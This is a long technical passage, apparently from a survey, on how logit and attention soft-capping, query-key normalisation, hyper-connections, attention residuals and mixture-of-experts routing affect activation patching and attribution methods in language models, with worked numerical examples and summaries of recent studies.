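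Reading the logits before the cap avoids these problems. The cap is the model's last operation before the softmax, so skipping it doesn't change any internal activations. Differences between raw logits are additive again, apart from the final normalisation. An experimenter who has saved only the capped logits $y$ can recover the raw ones as $c\,\mathrm{artanh}(y/c)$, but at a raw logit of 42 this multiplies any rounding error by 4.6.

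The capped difference is still the right measure of behaviour, because it equals the log odds that the model assigns to the two answers. Computing probabilities and KL divergence also requires the capped logits. It makes sense to report both the raw difference, for comparing components, and the capped difference, for describing the output.

*Limite 1B* (2026) describes a 48-layer model that caps its logits with a sigmoid $\sigma$ instead of a tanh, replacing each raw logit $z$ with $23\,\sigma((z+5)/7.5)$. The slope of this curve never exceeds 0.77, so a gap of 5 between two raw logits shrinks to about 3.8 or less.

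### Gradients through the final cap

The slope of the tanh cap is $1-\tanh^2(x/c)$. With a cap of 30, it is 0.97 at a raw logit of 5, 0.53 at 25 and 0.22 at 42. Attribution patching multiplies its estimates by the slope at the starting point, which causes errors when a patch moves a logit a long way. This example changes only the right answer's raw logit:

| Raw logit | True change after the cap | Gradient estimate |
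|---|---|---|
| 42 → 20 | −9.1 | −4.8 |
| 20 → 42 | +9.1 | +14.5 |

The estimate is about half the true size in one direction and 60% too large in the other. Averaging the sizes of the two estimates gives 9.6, which is much closer to the true size. Taking the gradient of the raw logit removes the error caused by the cap.

Tanyel and Ayvaz measured the cap's effect in Gemma-2-9B by running the same weights and prompts with and without it. They swapped the last residual state before the output and compared the true effect with an estimate that used the gradient midway between the states of the two patching runs. At that midpoint, the answers' raw logits had a median size of about 42, where the cap is quite flat. The estimate's median error was 6.1% with the cap and 3.3% without it. The other three families of large models ranged from 2.5% to 3.9%, so the cap accounted for the whole gap between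 Gemma and the others on this measure.

The cap causes a larger error in combination with the final normalisation layer. The average of two different states is shorter than the states themselves, so the layer divides it by a smaller scale and pushes the midpoint logits further out, to where the cap is flatter. On 57 tasks that included every prompt pair in both directions, the cap raised the true effect by about 13% relative to the estimate. Tanyel and Ayvaz calculate that the increase would have been about 3% if the logits had moved in a straight line.

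The error was larger for patches along a single direction. They used gradients to predict the largest effect any one direction could have, then searched for the direction with the largest actual effect. With the cap, the actual maximum was reliably above the prediction in 47 of 71 tasks, by a median of 26%. Without the cap, it was not reliably above the prediction in any task.

A cap also makes it easier to lower a high logit than to raise it. A raw logit of 42 becomes 26.6 after the cap, so a patch can raise the capped value by at most 3.4. This may explain another result from the same study, on sentences with words such as "ever". In Gemma-2-9B, lowering the original answer accounted for 72% of the largest possible effect, compared with 50% to 51% in the other models. Tanyel and Ayvaz did not test that explanation.

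These measurements cover only patches to the last state of one model. Nobody has yet shown how much the cap distorts a sweep over heads in earlier layers. The effects on direct logit attribution and apparent self-repair described above follow from the formula but are also untested.

### A cap of 50 does not prevent saturation

The attention cap acts on each score separately, so patching one key still changes only that key's scores. If a head gives "Mary" a score of 10 and "John" a score of 2, the cap changes these to 9.87 and 2.00, and the weight on "Mary" falls from 99.97% to 99.96%. A gap of 8 is enough to saturate the softmax, and the cap allows gaps of almost 100. Gradient estimates for this head's keys and queries are therefore about as poor as they would be without the cap.

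The cap does make a difference when scores are extreme. Scores of 100 and 60 become 48.2 and 41.7, so the gap shrinks from 40 to 6.5, but the head still gives the first token 99.9% of its attention. *Methods of improving LLM training stability* (2024) describes the cap as an adaptive softmax temperature because it softens the distribution only when scores are large.

Kramár and colleagues' softmax correction can handle the cap exactly, because the tanh is one more step in recomputing the attention weights. Methods that freeze the attention pattern need no change, because the cap is applied before the pattern is computed.

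### The lengths of queries and keys

An attention score depends on two lengths and an angle:

$$\frac{q\cdot k}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} = \frac{\|q\|\,\|k\|\cos\theta}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} .$$

Govindarajan, Sidén and colleagues (2026) explain in *QUEST* that a longer query vector sharpens the attention pattern, because it multiplies all the scores at that position, and that a longer key vector magnifies its token's scores, positive or negative, for every query. Swapping a key can therefore change how well its token matches a query, how strongly the token attracts attention in general, or both.

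Query-key normalisation removes most of the effect of length. Before the dot product, the model computes

$$\hat q = \gamma_q \odot \frac{q}{\mathrm{rms}(q)}, \qquad \hat k = \gamma_k \odot \frac{k}{\mathrm{rms}(k)},$$

where the gains $\gamma_q$ and $\gamma_k$ are learned and the same for every token. Tao, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization*, list Qwen 3, OLMo 3 and Gemma 3 among the models that do this.

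In the example below, a query $(1,0)$ attends to key A and a fixed key B, $(3,0)$. The normalised version rescales each key to length 5, and neither version divides by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$.

| Key A | Standard scores (A, B) | Attention to A | Normalised scores (A, B) | Attention to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4), original | 3, 3 | 50% | 3, 5 | 12% |
| (6, 8), twice as long | 6, 3 | 95% | 3, 5 | 12% |
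| (3, 0), second entry removed | 3, 3 | 50% | 5, 5 | 50% |

Doubling the key has a large effect in the standard head and none in the normalised one. Removing the key's second entry, where the query is zero, has no effect in the standard head. In the normalised head it raises the score from 3 to 5, because normalisation scales up the remaining entry to keep the key's length fixed. The final normalisation layer rescales in the same way, but here the rescaling happens within a single key.

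Tao and colleagues tested how much models use key lengths. In models with 190 million parameters, they shuffled key lengths across 128 texts, among tokens at the same position, and left each key's direction unchanged. This raised the prediction loss by 0.188 in the standard model and by 0.00012 in the one with normalised queries and keys. The shuffle amounts to a resample ablation of one number per key, and it shows that patching a key in a standard model can affect the output through the key's length as well as its direction. An experimenter can separate the two effects by patching only the length or only the direction.

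Normalisation does not rule out saturation either. *Shortcut Before Circuit* (2026) points out that a model can widen the range of the scores by raising the learned gains. With 128 entries per head and all gains equal to 1, scores lie between −11.3 and 11.3. Doubling all the gains extends the range to about ±45, close to the Gemma 2 cap.

### Before or after the normalisation

An experimenter can patch a query or key before or after the normalisation. The choice makes no difference when each head normalises its own vector and the experimenter swaps the whole vector, because the scale depends only on that vector. It does matter when the experimenter swaps only some directions or adds a vector, as the third row of the table shows. Gradients are better taken after the normalisation, because the score is linear in the normalised key and the normalisation then adds no error.

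Choi and colleagues distinguish models that normalise each head separately, such as Qwen3, from those that use one scale for all heads in a layer, such as Olmo 3. In the second design, even swapping a whole query affects other heads. If a layer has 32 heads with equally long queries and a patch doubles the length of one query, the shared scale rises by 4.6% and the scores of the 31 unpatched heads fall by 4.4%. Swapping the query after normalisation confines the change to one head.

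Normalised queries and keys also complicate the method that Kamath and colleagues use to split attention scores into contributions from pairs of features. The two normalisation scales depend on all the features at once, so the split is exact only if the experimenter freezes the scales. If the logits are capped, the contributions add up to the score before the tanh.

Two recent designs make keys harder to patch separately. *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) adds normalisation to latent attention without computing the full keys, so swapping a key requires a slower version that computes them explicitly. Gemma 4 reuses keys as values in its global attention layers, except in the two smallest models. Swapping the shared vector therefore changes both where a head attends and what it copies, and these effects can be separated only by patching after the point where the vector's two uses split.

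The Gemma 4 code in MaxText, an open library for training language models, normalises the values as well. If all value vectors have the same length, an attention sink can't have a short one, so its value would have to point in a direction that the output matrix shrinks. Looking for short value vectors would then not find sinks.

### What the software does

Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* lists both Gemma 2 caps as settings, with defaults of 30 for the final logits and 50 for the attention logits. Turning off the final cap gives the raw logits without changing the rest of the computation. Turning off the attention cap changes the attention patterns, so the experimenter would be studying a slightly different model. TransformerLens' *transformer lens.HookedTransformerConfig* also lists a separate setting for each cap.

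Fast attention code leaves no place to apply a capped model's tanh between the scores and the softmax. *Add attention and final logit soft-capping, update scaling factor to Gemma2* (abetlen, 2024) added both caps to llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, and disabled its fast attention code for Gemma 2.

Centring the unembedding matrix is also unsafe in a model with a final logit cap. Analysis tools often do this by subtracting the matrix's average over the vocabulary, which shifts every logit at a position by the same amount. The shift leaves GPT-2's probabilities unchanged, but in Gemma 2 it changes the output because the logits pass through the cap. The experimenter therefore has to leave the matrix as it is or centre only the raw logits used for attribution.

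## The layout of the residual stream

Normalisation and caps rescale what components write, but in most models the final stream is still the sum of the embedding and everything the layers wrote. Two properties of this sum make patching simple. Every output has a coefficient of 1, so a patch that changes one head's output by $\delta$ changes the final stream by exactly $\delta$, plus any resulting changes in what later layers write. The stream at a given layer and position also contains everything that earlier layers wrote there, so replacing it replaces all of that at once. Some newer models lack one or both of these properties because they run several parallel streams and mix them along the way, or give each layer its own weights for reading from every earlier layer.

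### Attention and MLP in sequence or in parallel

Even a single stream leaves one choice open, which is whether a layer's MLP reads what the heads in the same layer have just written. In most language models it does, as *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) notes. Leaving out normalisation, the two designs are

$$\text{sequential: } x^{l+1} = x^l + A(x^l) + M\big(x^l + A(x^l)\big), \qquad \text{parallel: } x^{l+1} = x^l + A(x^l) + M(x^l).$$

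GPT-2, Llama and Qwen2.5 use the sequential design. GPT-J and Pythia use the parallel one.

A sequential layer has four routes from its input to its output: through neither attention nor the MLP, through attention only, through the MLP only, and through attention and then the MLP. A parallel layer lacks the last route. Twelve parallel layers therefore have $3^{12}$, or about 530,000, routes, compared with $4^{12}$, or about 17 million, in the 12 sequential layers of GPT-2 small.

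Suppose the stream holds the value 1, a head adds 2 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and the MLP writes the amount by which its input exceeds 2. In a sequential layer, the clean MLP reads 3 and writes 1, so the stream ends at 4. Patching in the corrupted head output lowers the final value to 1, an effect of 3. In a parallel layer, the MLP reads 1 in both runs and writes nothing, so the same patch lowers the final value from 3 to 1, an effect of 2.

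In Pythia, a neuron that responds to something a head has copied must be in a later layer than that head, while in GPT-2 it can be in the same layer. GPT-2 also has a state between the attention and the MLP of each layer that an experimenter can patch, and Pythia does not. If path patching tests the effect of a head in layer 7 on a head in layer 8, the result in GPT-2 includes a route through the layer 7 MLP, but in Pythia no MLP lies between the two heads.

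Pythia and GPT-2 differ most in the last layer. In Pythia, only the final normalisation follows the last heads, so no MLP can compensate for their removal, and their direct and total effects differ only through the normalisation scale. In GPT-2, the last MLP still reads the output of the last heads. The Pythia and Qwen2.5 models that Venkatesh studied also differ in this way, which is one more reason not to attribute the differences between their circuits to shared keys and values.

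### Several streams side by side

Hyper-connections, a design from 2024, replace the single stream with $n$ parallel ones, usually four. The state at one token becomes a matrix $X_l$ with one row per stream. Each attention or MLP layer $F_l$, counted separately here, updates it as

$$X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l\, F_l(A_l X_l).$$

The read map $A_l$ contains $n$ weights that combine the streams into one ordinary vector for the layer to process. The write map $C_l$ contains $n$ weights that set how much of the layer's output is added to each stream. The mixer $B_l$, an $n \times n$ matrix, mixes the streams that bypass the layer. With one stream and all three maps equal to 1, the update is the ordinary residual update.

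*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models with 1.6 trillion and 284 billion parameters that use this layout with four streams. In the smaller one, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, each stream has 4,096 entries, so the state at one token has 16,384 entries. The attention and MLP layers still read and write vectors of 4,096 entries.

The mixers multiply from layer to layer, which makes plain hyper-connections unstable. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *mHC* that the product of many mixers in a 27-billion-parameter model could amplify a signal up to 3,000 times. Their remedy, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), forces each mixer to be doubly stochastic, meaning its entries are non-negative and every row and column sums to 1. The software exponentiates the raw entries and then rescales columns and rows in turn, 20 times over. This reduced the worst amplification to about 1.6 times. The model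 with mHC scored 63.4 on a general-knowledge test, against 59.0 for an ordinary residual stream, and 53.8 against 46.7 on school mathematics. Training took 6.7% longer.

### What happens to one layer's output

Let $y_i$ be the output of layer $i$ and let $r$ be the map that combines the streams into one vector at the very end. In a model with $L$ layers, unrolling the update gives $y_i$ a coefficient of

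$$c_i = r\, B_{L-1} B_{L-2} \cdots B_{i+1}\, C_i .$$

The coefficient $c_i$ is a single number for each token, because the maps mix streams and never mix the entries of a vector. The output $y_i$ therefore keeps its direction through to the end and changes only in size. Direct logit attribution still works if the experimenter multiplies each component's contribution by $c_i$, which is no longer 1 and differs between layers, tokens and prompts.

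The output does not stay in one place, however. Take two streams and the same mixer at every layer:

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B^k = \frac12 \begin{pmatrix} 1+0.8^k & 1-0.8^k \\ 1-0.8^k & 1+0.8^k \end{pmatrix}.$$

A layer writes its output into stream 1 only. The table shows where that output is after a number of further layers.

| Further layers | Share in stream 1 | Share in stream 2 |
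|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 5 | 66% | 34% |
| 10 | 55% | 45% |

After ten layers, five of each kind, the layer's output is split about 55 to 45 between the streams. Swapping stream 1 at that point replaces just over half of that output and leaves the rest in stream 2. It also replaces parts of many other layers' outputs.

The total across the two streams stays at 100% because the columns of the mixer sum to 1. If the final map weights all streams equally, mixing has no effect on $c_i$. If it weights stream 1 at 0.8 and stream 2 at 0.2, this layer's coefficient is 0.80 when the layer writes and falls to 0.53 ten layers later.

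The place of the patch therefore matters more than in an ordinary model:

| What the experimenter swaps | What changes |
|---|---|
| A head's or layer's output, before the write map | That component's contribution to every stream |
| The vector that the read map produces | What one layer reads, and nothing that bypasses that layer |
| One stream | Part of what many earlier layers wrote |
| All the streams together | Everything that earlier layers wrote at that token |

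In a model with several residual streams, patching all of them at once corresponds to an ordinary residual-stream patch. Patching only one has no equivalent in a single-stream model, and its effect depends on how much the streams mixed before that point.

### Freezing or recomputing the maps

DeepSeek V4 computes all three maps from the current state $X_l$, so they vary from token to token. Patching the state therefore changes the maps of later layers, which rescales contributions that were not patched. The normalisation scale causes the same problem, but here 24 numbers per layer can change instead of one.

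In this example, component P writes 2 into stream 1, component Q writes 3 into stream 2, and a later layer reads the streams with weights 0.6 and 0.4, so it reads $1.2 + 1.2 = 2.4$. If the experimenter sets P's output to zero and holds the read weights fixed, the layer reads 1.2. If the model instead recomputes the weights as 0.3 and 0.7, the layer reads 2.1. The measured effect of removing P is then 0.3 instead of 1.2, only because the layer now gives Q more weight.

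Freezing the maps at their values from the unpatched run isolates what a component contributes under the original routing, so it leaves out any effect that works by changing the routing. Storing the maps takes little memory, about 2,000 numbers per token for the 86 attention and MLP layers of DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In an ordinary model, replacing the whole state of the corrupted run with the clean state at every token must reproduce the clean output, which is a useful check. The check fails when the maps are frozen from the corrupted run, because the clean state then passes through the corrupted run's maps.

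Recomputing the maps gives the model's actual response to the patch, but mixes the component's own contribution with changes in how the model routes everything else. It makes sense to patch with the maps both frozen and recomputed, then report the difference, as with direct and total effects. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash computes each layer's read map one layer earlier, so a patch to one layer's output cannot change how the next layer reads the streams, but can change how the layer after that does.

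### Removing and restoring streams

Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, trained an mHC model with four streams and 781 million parameters, about the size of GPT-2 large, and ran the first patching experiments on this layout. The model knew the answer to only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts, so instead of scoring the right answer, as Meng and colleagues had done in GPT-2 XL, they measured the KL divergence between the original and patched outputs. This measures how much a patch changed the prediction, but not whether it restored the right answer.

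In one experiment, one word of a prompt was replaced, and one stream at one layer was swapped between the runs on the original and altered prompts. Streams 0 and 2 had larger effects than streams 1 and 3. Stream 2 kept its influence into the middle layers, while the effects of the others were small or faded.

Their main experiment zeroed two streams at one layer and then restored one of the two, with the mixing maps frozen at their values from the untouched run. The score is the share of the damage that the restored stream undoes:

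$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{\text{KL with one stream still zeroed}}{\text{KL with both zeroed}} .$$

The table gives the average over layers.

| Streams zeroed | Recovery from restoring one | Recovery from restoring the other |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | stream 0: 84% | stream 1: 59% |
| 0 and 2 | stream 0: 81% | stream 2: 75% |
| 0 and 3 | stream 0: 71% | stream 3: 66% |
| 1 and 2 | stream 1: 58% | stream 2: 81% |
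| 1 and 3 | stream 1: 67% | stream 3: 82% |
| 2 and 3 | stream 2: 73% | stream 3: 72% |

Stream 1 matters less than the other stream in every pair that includes it. Peng and colleagues highlight the gap between streams 1 and 3, because the two streams' activations are similar by a standard measure. Streams with similar activations can therefore differ in importance.

They also conclude that streams 0 and 2 are redundant, since restoring either one recovers most of the loss. The scores support this less well. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in the logits. Suppose two streams each supply half of what later layers need, and neither can replace the other. Zeroing both removes two units and gives a divergence of 4. Restoring one leaves one unit missing and a divergence of 1, so the recovery is 75%. The scores of 75% and 81% are close to this. Zeroing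 whole streams is a large change, so the square law is only a rough guide here, but a recovery above 50% does not establish redundancy.

### How DeepSeek-V4-Flash uses its streams

*How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues at Huawei, 2026) examines a far larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It normalises the read and write weights at each layer so that they add up to 1, then computes an effective number of streams, $1/\sum_j p_j^2$, where $p_j$ is the share of stream $j$. This number is 1 if one stream takes all the weight and 4 if the four share it equally. It averaged 2.0 for reading and 1.8 for writing, so a typical layer uses about two of the four streams.

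The two streams used most change with depth. Streams 0 and 1 were the most heavily read at 32 of the 44 attention and MLP layers in the first half of the network, and streams 2 and 3 at 36 of the 42 in the second half. Of all the layers, 38% read mainly from one stream and wrote mainly to another. A sweep that patches stream 2 at every depth would therefore patch a state whose role changes between layers.

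Zhao and colleagues then altered the maps while the trained model ran and measured its perplexity on web text.

| Change | Perplexity | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.16 | |
| Mixers in layers 22–42 set to the identity (no mixing) | 11.37 | 1.9% |
| Mixers in layers 0–21 set to the identity | 15.78 | 41.4% |
| Mixers in layers 0–21 fixed at their average over many texts | 11.18 | 0.2% |
| Three largest read weights kept at each layer and token | 11.42 | 2.4% |
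| Two largest read weights kept | 12.51 | 12.1% |
| Two largest write weights kept | 12.72 | 14.0% |

Most of the weight goes to about two streams, but the third still matters. Keeping only two write weights caused the increase of 12% to 14% and cut accuracy on school mathematics from 96% to 58%.

Replacing the early mixers with fixed averages hardly harmed the model, so their variation from token to token contributes little to its predictions. The 0.2% result therefore suggests that an experimenter loses little by freezing these mixers during a patch. It does not cover the read and write maps, which Zhao and colleagues did not fix at their averages. Within one text, most tokens had the same most heavily weighted stream (87% for reading and 91% for writing), but the weights themselves can still vary.

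Their measure of mixing, converted into shares, implies that an average mixer in layers 0–21 keeps about 91% of each stream in place, close to the 90% in the two-stream example, though a few layers do most of the mixing. In layers 22–42 the share is about 98%. Zhao and colleagues describe these late mixers as near the identity, and removing them does little harm. But if the part that leaves a stream spreads evenly over the other three, 42 mixers at 98.2% would leave only about half of a layer's output in the stream it started in. This seems not to matter for predictions, but an experimenter who wants to know which stream holds a given layer's output has to multiply the mixers together.

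### Stream collapse in small models

Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, trained small four-stream models, with 120 and 360 million parameters, and found that one stream came to dominate. After the first layers, each layer read mostly from that stream and wrote mostly to it, and its norm grew much larger than those of the other streams. They also trained a sparse dictionary to split the activations into interpretable features, and from layer 4 onward most of the features were in that stream.

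The proposed explanation for this imbalance is that the streams start out identical, because the model copies the embedding into each one. If one stream gains a small advantage early in training, layers write more to it, it grows, and later layers read more of it. The imbalance appeared with 2, 4, 8 and 16 streams and was strongest with 2. Giving each stream its own learned scaling at the start, close to 1, reduced the imbalance and lowered the smaller model's perplexity from 26.2 to 25.7.

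In a second experiment, Alimaskina and colleagues set most mixers to the identity and trained only every sixth one. The smaller model's perplexity improved slightly, from 26.2 to 25.9, and the larger one's stayed at 24.5. These results are compatible with the 41% loss in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, because Zhao and colleagues removed mixers that the finished model had come to rely on. In this experiment, the rest of the model could adapt to the fixed mixers during training.

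For patching, a collapsed model behaves almost like a single-stream one, because swapping the dominant stream swaps nearly everything. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is an mHC model that did not collapse. The models differ in size by a factor of hundreds, in training data, and in how their mixers are built, and no study has isolated the cause.

The near-identity pattern may come partly from initialization. The small models used mHC-lite, a version that needs less compute and builds each mixer as a weighted average of permutation matrices, which only reorder the streams. According to *cmHC* (2026), such mixers stay close to whichever permutation they start from, whether or not it is the identity. If the starting permutation swaps streams 1 and 2, a layer's output switches streams at every later layer with hardly any mixing, so an experimenter who patches stream 1 at successive layers patches different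 content each time. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) argues that the doubly stochastic constraint itself limits what the mixers can express.

Designers have started to simplify the layout or change how the streams are trained. Zhao and colleagues list Hy4-preview, a Tencent model, which keeps four streams but fixes the mixers at the identity. A layer's output therefore stays in the proportions the layer wrote, and the coefficient reduces to $c_i = r\,C_i$. *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) trains different streams on different objectives, which could give each stream a role that an experimenter knows in advance.

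### Do heads look the same?

An informal study on a research forum compared three models of 781 million parameters, trained alike except that one had a single residual stream, one used mHC and one used mHC-lite. Induction heads and previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one, appeared in earlier layers in the multi-stream models than in the single-stream model. Induction heads still showed the diagonal attention stripe by which researchers usually recognise them. Many previous-token heads in the mHC model lacked this stripe, and their patterns looked more like those of heads attending to a sink. The study found them by ablation and path patching instead.

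The results are suggestive at most, because they come from one model of each kind, and the ablation test for previous-token heads used a single sentence about Mary and John, in which many other kinds of head also matter. A head that affects that sentence without showing the usual pattern may not be a previous-token head.

The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to the stream at an intermediate layer to see what the model would predict from it. With this method, the mHC model reached 90% of its final accuracy by layer 22, the single-stream model by layer 31 and the mHC-lite model by layer 35. In the mHC model, three of the four streams gave the same top word, while in mHC-lite the streams gave different words. With several streams, the experimenter has to choose which to read or how to combine them, and the result can depend on that choice.

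### Choosing among earlier layers

Attention residuals remove the running sum between distant layers. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, who work on the Kimi models, replace it with a weighted average over the outputs of earlier layers. In the notation of *Depth Memory* (2026), with $v_0$ the embedding and $v_i$ the output of layer $i$, layer $l$ reads

$$a_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1} \alpha_{l,i}\, v_i, \qquad \alpha_{l,i} = \frac{\exp\big(q_l^\top\, \mathrm{RMSNorm}(v_i)\big)}{\sum_{j=0}^{l-1} \exp\big(q_l^\top\, \mathrm{RMSNorm}(v_j)\big)} .$$

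Each layer $l$ has a learned query vector $q_l$, which is the same for every input. The keys are the normalised outputs, so the weights still vary from token to token. This mechanism attends over depth at one token, while ordinary attention between tokens continues inside the layers.

Keeping every earlier output takes a lot of memory, so large models use a block version. Layers within a block add up their outputs as usual, and the softmax assigns weights to the embedding, the sums of completed blocks and the partial sum of the current one. Chen and colleagues trained a model with 48 billion parameters this way and report better results on every task they tested. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a larger model with blocks of eight layers, again counting attention and MLP separately. A guide on Sebastian Raschka's website, also titled *Attention Residuals*, puts the additional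 compute at about 4% in training and 2% in inference.

Attention residuals remove both properties that make an ordinary stream easy to patch. The coefficient on a layer's output, $\alpha_{l,i}$, depends on the layer that reads it, and no single vector holds everything the earlier layers wrote. In GPT-2, replacing the stream at the start of layer 8 replaces everything that layers 0 to 7 wrote at that token. In a model with attention residuals, replacing $a_8$ changes only what layer 8 reads, because layer 9 computes its own input from the stored outputs. A standard sweep over layers and positions would therefore test something much narrower than in GPT-2. To reproduce the ordinary patch, the experimenter has to replace every stored output or, in the block version, the embedding, the completed sums and the partial sum.

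A patch to one output also changes the weight that output receives, because the output serves as both key and value. Suppose a late layer reads two sources with equal scores, so each gets a weight of 0.5. At full weight, the sources would add 2.0 and 1.0 to the logit difference, so together they add 1.5. If the experimenter replaces the first source with one that adds nothing and freezes the weights, the total falls to 0.5. If the experimenter recomputes the weights and the swap lowers the first source's score by 2, its weight drops to 0.12, the other's rises to 0.88, and the total falls only to 0.88. The measured effect is then 0.62 instead of 1.0. Hyper-connections involve the same choice between freezing and recomputing the weights. Here, the softmax makes the two results differ whenever the patch changes the output's direction.

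Attention residuals also make some interventions easier. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) points out that in an additive stream the output of layer 3 is still present at layer 30, but layer 30 cannot read it separately. With attention residuals it can, and an experimenter can see how much weight it gave that output. The experimenter can also replace layer 3's output in layer 30's input alone by changing one term of a weighted average. The block version allows this only for whole blocks. The multi-head version runs several softmaxes over the same sources, so each earlier output has several weights.

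### Routing weight and causal effect

The weights $\alpha$ do not necessarily show which earlier layers matter. *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (Javadov, 2026) tested this on two models with 0.6 billion parameters and 28 layers. One was trained with block attention residuals, and the other, a control, was an ordinary Qwen3-style model loaded into the same code with a fixed schedule of weights. The software displays routing weights for both, but the control's weights depend only on the number of sources, not on the text.

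Each prompt gave two to four pairs, such as a name and a colour, then asked for the value that belonged to one of the names, and the model chose among four answers. Javadov sorted the sources into four groups: the embedding, the current partial block, the block completed just before it, and all older blocks. To remove a group, he set its weights to zero and rescaled the others to add up to 1. He then measured the drop in the log-probability of the right answer across 200 prompts.

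In the control, 84% of the weight was on the current block, exactly as the schedule predicts. Removing that group cut accuracy from 56% to 31%, and removing any other group changed almost nothing. The trained model, which got 54% of the questions right, gave these results:

| Layer type | Source | Average weight | Drop in log-probability when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Older blocks | 0.37 | 1.89 |
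| | Current block | 0.34 | 2.44 |
| | Embedding | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| | Previous block | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| MLP | Current block | 0.60 | 1.25 |
| | Embedding | 0.23 | 6.38 |
| | Previous block | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| | Older blocks | 0.08 | −0.19 |

The source with the largest weight did not have the largest effect in either the attention or the MLP layers. In the MLP layers, the embedding had well under half the current block's weight but five times its effect. The effects were also concentrated at particular depths, which an average over the whole network hides. All of the embedding's effect came from MLP layers in the first third of the network, and nearly all of the older blocks' effect came from attention layers in the last third.

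Javadov concludes that average weight and causal importance differ sharply. The table also supports a milder conclusion. The four pathways with the most weight also have the four largest effects, so the weights distinguished the pathways that matter from those that don't, but did not rank the ones that matter correctly.

Some of the mismatch may come from how he measured the two quantities. He took the weights at the final token of prompts that the model answered correctly, while the ablations were not limited to that token or to those prompts. The embedding's large effect could arise at earlier tokens, where the model first processes the names and values. The weights also don't account for the length of each source vector. The model normalises the keys but averages the unnormalised outputs, so a source with a small weight and a long vector can contribute more than one with a large weight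 and a short vector. Attention weights between tokens can be misleading for the same reason, as they are for attention sinks. Multiplying each weight by the length of its source would give a fairer predictor, and testing it against the ablation results would only require recording the lengths.

The result covers one trained model and one artificial task, on which both models were right only about half the time (chance is 25%). Removing a group and rescaling the rest tests whether the model depends on that route. A route with no measured effect may still carry information that another route can supply. Javadov suggests checking the previous block by patching its contents directly to see whether the model uses them.

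## Expert routing and recurrent layers

The weights in hyper-connections and attention residuals change smoothly when a patch changes the residual stream. Routing in a mixture-of-experts layer also depends on the stream, but part of the routing is a discrete choice of which experts to run, so a small patch can change the layer's output abruptly.

### How expert routing works

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces a transformer's single MLP with many MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The router multiplies the stream vector $x$ by a matrix to get one score $s_i$ per expert and keeps the $k$ highest. The layer then writes

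$$y=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{top-}k(s)} g_i\,E_i(x),$$

where $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$ and the weights $g_i$ come from a softmax of the scores. Mixtral 8x7B picks 2 of 8 experts for each token, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B picks 8 of 256.

A mixture-of-experts layer outputs a weighted sum over the experts its router chooses, and an experimenter can patch each expert's term in that sum like the output of an attention head. A patch further upstream is harder to interpret because it changes the layer's input $x$, which can change which experts are chosen. The experts' outputs and weights change smoothly with $x$, but when expert $b$ replaces expert $a$, the layer's output jumps by $g\,(E_b(x)-E_a(x))$, where $g$ is the weight both experts have when their scores are equal.

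Suppose a router picks the one expert with the highest score. Expert A has a score of 1.0 and adds 2 to the logit difference, while expert B has a score of 0.8 and subtracts 1. A patch that lowers A's score by 0.1 changes nothing, but one that lowers it by 0.3 makes the router switch to B, which reduces the logit difference by 3. The gradient through the scores is zero in both cases. As *ProbMoE* (2026) explains, ordinary backpropagation passes only through the weights of the chosen experts and skips the choice.

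The risk of a switch depends on the margin between the lowest chosen score and the highest rejected one, which is 0.2 here. *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) notes that the same error in the router's input can leave the chosen experts unchanged when the margin is large and change them when it is small. If no score moves by as much as half the margin, the choice cannot change, so the margins saved from the unpatched run show which tokens are at risk.

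### Fixed or free routing

More gradient steps do not solve the problem. Let $f(t)$ be the output measure as an activation moves from its original value at $t=0$ to its patched value at $t=1$, with switches at the points $\tau_j$. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, split the true effect into

$$f(1)-f(0)=\int_0^1 f'(t)\,dt+\sum_j\big[f(\tau_j^+)-f(\tau_j^-)\big].$$

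Gradient methods approach the integral as the number of steps grows, and they miss the sum of jumps however many steps they take.

To measure this, Xu and colleagues replaced active experts with inactive ones at the last token of multiple-choice questions, in two or three layers at once. They tracked the logit of the reference answer minus that of a strong competitor. They ran each replacement twice in the real model, once with later layers free to choose their experts and once with the original experts held fixed, though the weights given to those experts could still change. When free to choose, later layers changed their experts in 91.5% of cases in Qwen3.6 and 83.5% in Gemma 4. The estimate in the table is the five-step second-order correction described earlier.

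| Mean size, in logits | Qwen3.6, free | Qwen3.6, fixed | Gemma 4, free | Gemma 4, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True effect | 0.108 | 0.098 | 0.401 | 0.372 |
| Error of the estimate | 0.055 | 0.0002 | 0.122 | 0.0014 |

Fixing the later experts removed almost all of the error, while increasing the steps from five to 20 with free routing removed almost none. However, fixing the routing also changed the true effects of individual replacements, even though the effects were nearly as large overall as with free routing. For a given replacement, the two effects differed by 0.058 on average in Qwen3.6, more than half the size of a typical effect, and by 0.123 in Gemma 4. A fixed-routing estimate is therefore accurate for a replacement's effect with the experts held fixed, but not necessarily for its effect when routing can change.

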